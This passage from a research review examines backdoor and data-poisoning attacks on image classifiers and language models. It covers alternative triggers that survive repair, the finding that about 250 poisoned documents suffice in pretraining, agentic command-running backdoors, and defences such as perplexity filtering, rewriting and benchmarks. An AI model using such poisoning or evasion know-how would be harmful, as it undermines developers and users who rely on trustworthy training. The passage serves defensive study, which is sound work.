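Nearly all comparisons measure the ASR with the trigger the attacker used in training. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that other patterns can activate the same backdoor. Wu and colleagues had seen a simple version of this on CIFAR-10, where a patch could still set off the backdoor after it was moved from one top corner to the other. This didn't hold on CIFAR-100.

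The newer paper searches for alternative triggers systematically. Let φ(x) be the network's internal features for an image x. The attacker averages these features over clean images and over triggered ones, subtracts the first average from the second, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction d, along which the trigger moves images in feature space. The attacker then alters each image to maximise

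−CE(f(x), target) + β φ(x) · d,

where CE is the cross-entropy loss of the network f for the target label. The first term pushes the network towards the target label, and the second pushes the image's features in the same direction as the original trigger, with β setting the balance. No pixel may change by more than about an eighth of its range.

The authors tried this on CIFAR-10 networks after two repair methods, BAN and NAD, which both fine-tune a backdoored network:

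| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware (a different trigger for each image) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

By the usual measure, most of these repairs were almost perfect, since a network with no backdoor would score about 10%. But ordinary networks are also easy to fool with small changes designed for each image. If the backdoor is responsible, the same search should succeed much less often on networks that were never poisoned. The paper tested clean networks only with the original triggers, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from a surviving backdoor.

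The paper tests repairs to networks that are already trained, but one of them closely resembles augmentation. It fine-tunes the network on images that carry the attacker's trigger and their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance in most cases, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. An augmentation defence that trains on triggered images might have the same weakness, because the poisons stay in the training data and the network may still learn part of the backdoor. A filter that removed every poison would leave no backdoor for another trigger to activate, but one that missed a few might not be any safer. Searching for alternative triggers in networks trained with each kind of defence, and in matching networks trained without poisons, would test this.

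## What changes when the model is a language model?

Nearly all the comparisons so far used image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A chatbot is trained on documents, or on prompts paired with responses, and a backdoor can make it produce almost any kind of text. The definitions of trigger and success therefore have to change, and some defences need much more compute.

### Triggers, classes and scores

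A text trigger can be a nonsense phrase, an ordinary word, a topic or a date. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that some image attacks need adapting for text because it consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). Some defences also need adapting, such as mixup, which can blend two photographs but not two words, because there is no token halfway between "airplane" and "truck".

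Some filters rely on classes, which open-ended responses don't have. Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one class at a time, and Kim and Lee point out that a filter for words that correlate strongly with a label works only for text classification. Many filters also start by training a model on the whole pool, which for a large language model could double the already high cost of training.

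Some text backdoors are easy to score, because a program can check for a fixed command or a switch to German. If the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, each response needs a judge, which is usually another language model. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successful. A true attack success rate (ASR) of 90% would then appear as 81.5%, and a backdoor that never worked would appear to have an ASR of 5%.

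A language model can have a high attack success rate (ASR) even before it is poisoned. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that an unpoisoned Mistral 7B complied with 83% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. After poisoning, the average over five attacks was 89%. For Llama 2 13B, the figures were 16% and 90%. The final ASRs are almost the same, but poisoning raised Mistral's by only 6 percentage points and Llama's by 74.

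The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. This is reasonable if the attacker needs to succeed only once, but a model with an 8% chance of producing the command in each answer would score 93%.

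### A near-constant number of poisons

Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models saw more clean data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran every combination with three random seeds.

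A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

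The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR. In another test, a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took between 50 and 90 poisons to reach an ASR of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a much bigger effect, as cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90.

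They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger that still get a normal response. This partly replaces robust accuracy, which requires a single correct answer.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

The tool-use backdoor in *SilentCall* followed the same rule over 161 fine-tuning runs, but with a threshold of about 750 poisons. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Clean data also affected how backdoored models behaved without the trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisons, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisons outnumbered clean examples.

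The 250 figure doesn't apply to every behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining that makes an agent run the attacker's command, then put the models through ordinary post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. With a rare string as the trigger, 500,000 poisoned documents gave a 4-billion-parameter model an ASR of 20.0%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 2,500 documents, the ASR was 1.4%. These are single runs, but they suggest that complex behaviours that must survive post-training need far more poison than a backdoor that outputs gibberish.

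*ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across behaviours and model sizes. Backdoors that cause misclassification succeeded nearly 100% of the time on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model was the most susceptible to backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor makes a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding 100,000 clean examples raised the rate to 72.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were. Perhaps the model needs examples with other names to learn that "Michael" matters.

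The share of poisoned data still affects the model's general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that corrupting a fraction ε of the pretraining data raised perplexity on clean text by approximately Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. They didn't test backdoors, and their poison rates were higher than those in backdoor research.

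### Consequences for testing defences

According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier work on attacks and defences used poison rates of 5% or lower. Depending on the size of the dataset, even 1% can be too little poison for an attack to work or far more than it needs. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, 1% of 1,000 examples would be 10 poisons, too few for the attack to work even without a defence. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 1% of the pretraining data would be about 1.5 million documents, roughly 6,000 times as many as the attacker needed. A test at a fixed percentage therefore understates the threat to large datasets, because it suggests that attackers need far more poison than they do. It would be better to vary the number of poisons and the amount of clean data separately.

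The result also weakens the case for dilution. A hundredfold increase in clean data barely helped in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Those runs made a single pass through the data, so the model trained on every poison once, however much clean data there was. If the number of training steps were fixed instead, the model would train on fewer of the poisons as clean data increased, and dilution might help more.

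The content and timing of the clean data can matter more than the amount. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the ASR below 30%. However, the examples targeted the backdoor's behaviour, which a real defender may not know.

Removing enough poisoned documents is also difficult. Suppose a filter must leave no more than 100, a number that failed to implant a backdoor in pretraining. It would have to catch 80% of 500 poisoned documents, but 99.6% of 25,000, and even 25,000 would be less than 0.02% of the largest model's training data.

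### Filtering by perplexity

One text filter needs no model trained on the suspect pool. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* proposed it:

1. Choose an existing language model.
2. Use it to calculate the perplexity of every training example.
3. Rank the examples from highest to lowest.
4. Remove a chosen number from the top, then train on the rest.

Suppose the language model gives each of ten words a probability of 1 in 50, so the perplexity is 50. If a nonsense trigger with a probability of 1 in 5 million replaces one of the words, the perplexity rises to 158. In a 200-word example, the same trigger raises it only to 53, which could easily go unnoticed.

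Outlier-word removal avoids this problem by scoring individual words. The defender deletes each word in turn, recalculates the perplexity, and removes the words whose deletion lowers it most. The rest of the example stays, so the method is partway between filtering and augmentation. Souly and colleagues warn that looking for anomalies can produce false positives because real text contains so many anomalies.

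At this scale, false positives waste a lot of clean training data. The gibberish documents in the pretraining experiments should have very high perplexity, so a filter might catch them. But if it removed 1% of the largest model's training data and caught all 250 of them, it would still discard about 6,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one.

Other poisons don't have unusually high perplexity. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), the poisoned examples repeated the original instruction, so their average perplexity was lower than that of the clean ones. Removing the examples with the highest perplexity would mostly have removed clean data. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisons were ordinary prose that stated the attacker's rule as a fact, so a perplexity filter would also have little to detect in them.

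### Rewriting the training data

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes an augmentation defence that keeps every example but changes its wording:

1. Before fine-tuning, give each training example to a language model.
2. Have that model write a benign version of the example.
3. Replace the original with the new version.
4. Fine-tune on the rewritten dataset in the usual way.

A nonsense phrase is likely to disappear in step 2 because it adds nothing to the meaning. The paper reports that rewriting also works against harmful examples with no trigger, so it probably changes harmful responses too. A trigger that is part of the meaning, such as a user's name or the topic of a question, would be harder to remove without damaging the example. Rewriting a few thousand fine-tuning examples takes little compute, but rewriting the 260 billion tokens used to pretrain the largest model in Souly and colleagues'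 study would take a lot.

In *P2P* (2025), the defender instead adds harmless triggers to some training examples and gives those examples alternative labels, which creates a backdoor that the defender controls. This resembles PDB, the defence for image classifiers that overrides the attacker's backdoor with a stronger one.

No dedicated study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare filtering with augmentation on the same language model. Two benchmarks might have been expected to make this comparison, but neither does.

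### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* provides shared code for eight attacks, and its data-poisoning experiments use the same fine-tuning settings for each attack. It also measures ASR with and without the trigger. None of its seven defences filters or augments the training data. One asks GPT-4 whether a prompt contains a trigger. The other six change the finished model or the way it generates text. These are their average results on Llama 2 7B against two kinds of backdoor, one that makes the model refuse ordinary requests and one that makes it comply with harmful ones:

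| Defence | ASR, refusal | ASR, harmful compliance | Data or tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 100 clean examples |
| Quantisation | 81.5% | 83.0% | No data |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | Wikipedia text |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% | Best temperature chosen for each task |
| CleanGen (replaces suspicious tokens) | 0.1% | 42.2% | No data; recommended settings |
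| CROW (trains for consistency between layers) | 4.7% | 85.6% | Clean data; default settings |

The paper's table of defences gives 96.1% for harmful compliance with no defence. That figure and the five results behind it are identical to those for sentiment misclassification, so they are probably a copying error. The 84.2% above comes from the paper's main table of attacks. Against that baseline, five of the six defences made almost no difference, although they appear to lower the ASR by 10 to 13 points when compared with 96.1%.

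The defences also had unequal advantages, since only some received clean data and only the temperature method had a separate search for each task. The harmful-compliance attack used 400 poisoned and 400 clean examples, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the defences work against a few hundred poisoned examples in a very large dataset.

### BackdoorMBTI

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers images, text and audio with 17 attacks and seven defences. It standardises data processing, poisoning and evaluation, uses a default poison rate of 10%, and excludes the target class when testing attacks. Its text experiments use BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

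The defences receive different inputs. Activation clustering gets the poisoned dataset, fine-tuning gets clean data, and another method gets only the finished model. Yu and colleagues score filters only on detection. They tried retraining on the filtered data but considered the results too poor to be meaningful, so readers can't compare the filters' final attack success rate with that of other defences. The benchmark classes data augmentation as a preprocessing defence, a category it doesn't yet support.

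Activation clustering did badly on text. Against an attack that inserts a fixed sentence, it caught 34% of the poisoned examples, and its published scores imply that only about 9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since 10% of the dataset was poisoned, flagging examples at random would have worked about as well.

A two-class task also makes robust accuracy redundant. If the attacker's target label is "positive" and every triggered test review is negative, any review not labelled positive is labelled correctly, so robust accuracy is always 100% minus the ASR. After fine-pruning, one BERT model had an ASR of 0% and a robust accuracy of 100%, but its clean accuracy was only 50.9%, so it was probably giving every review the same label.
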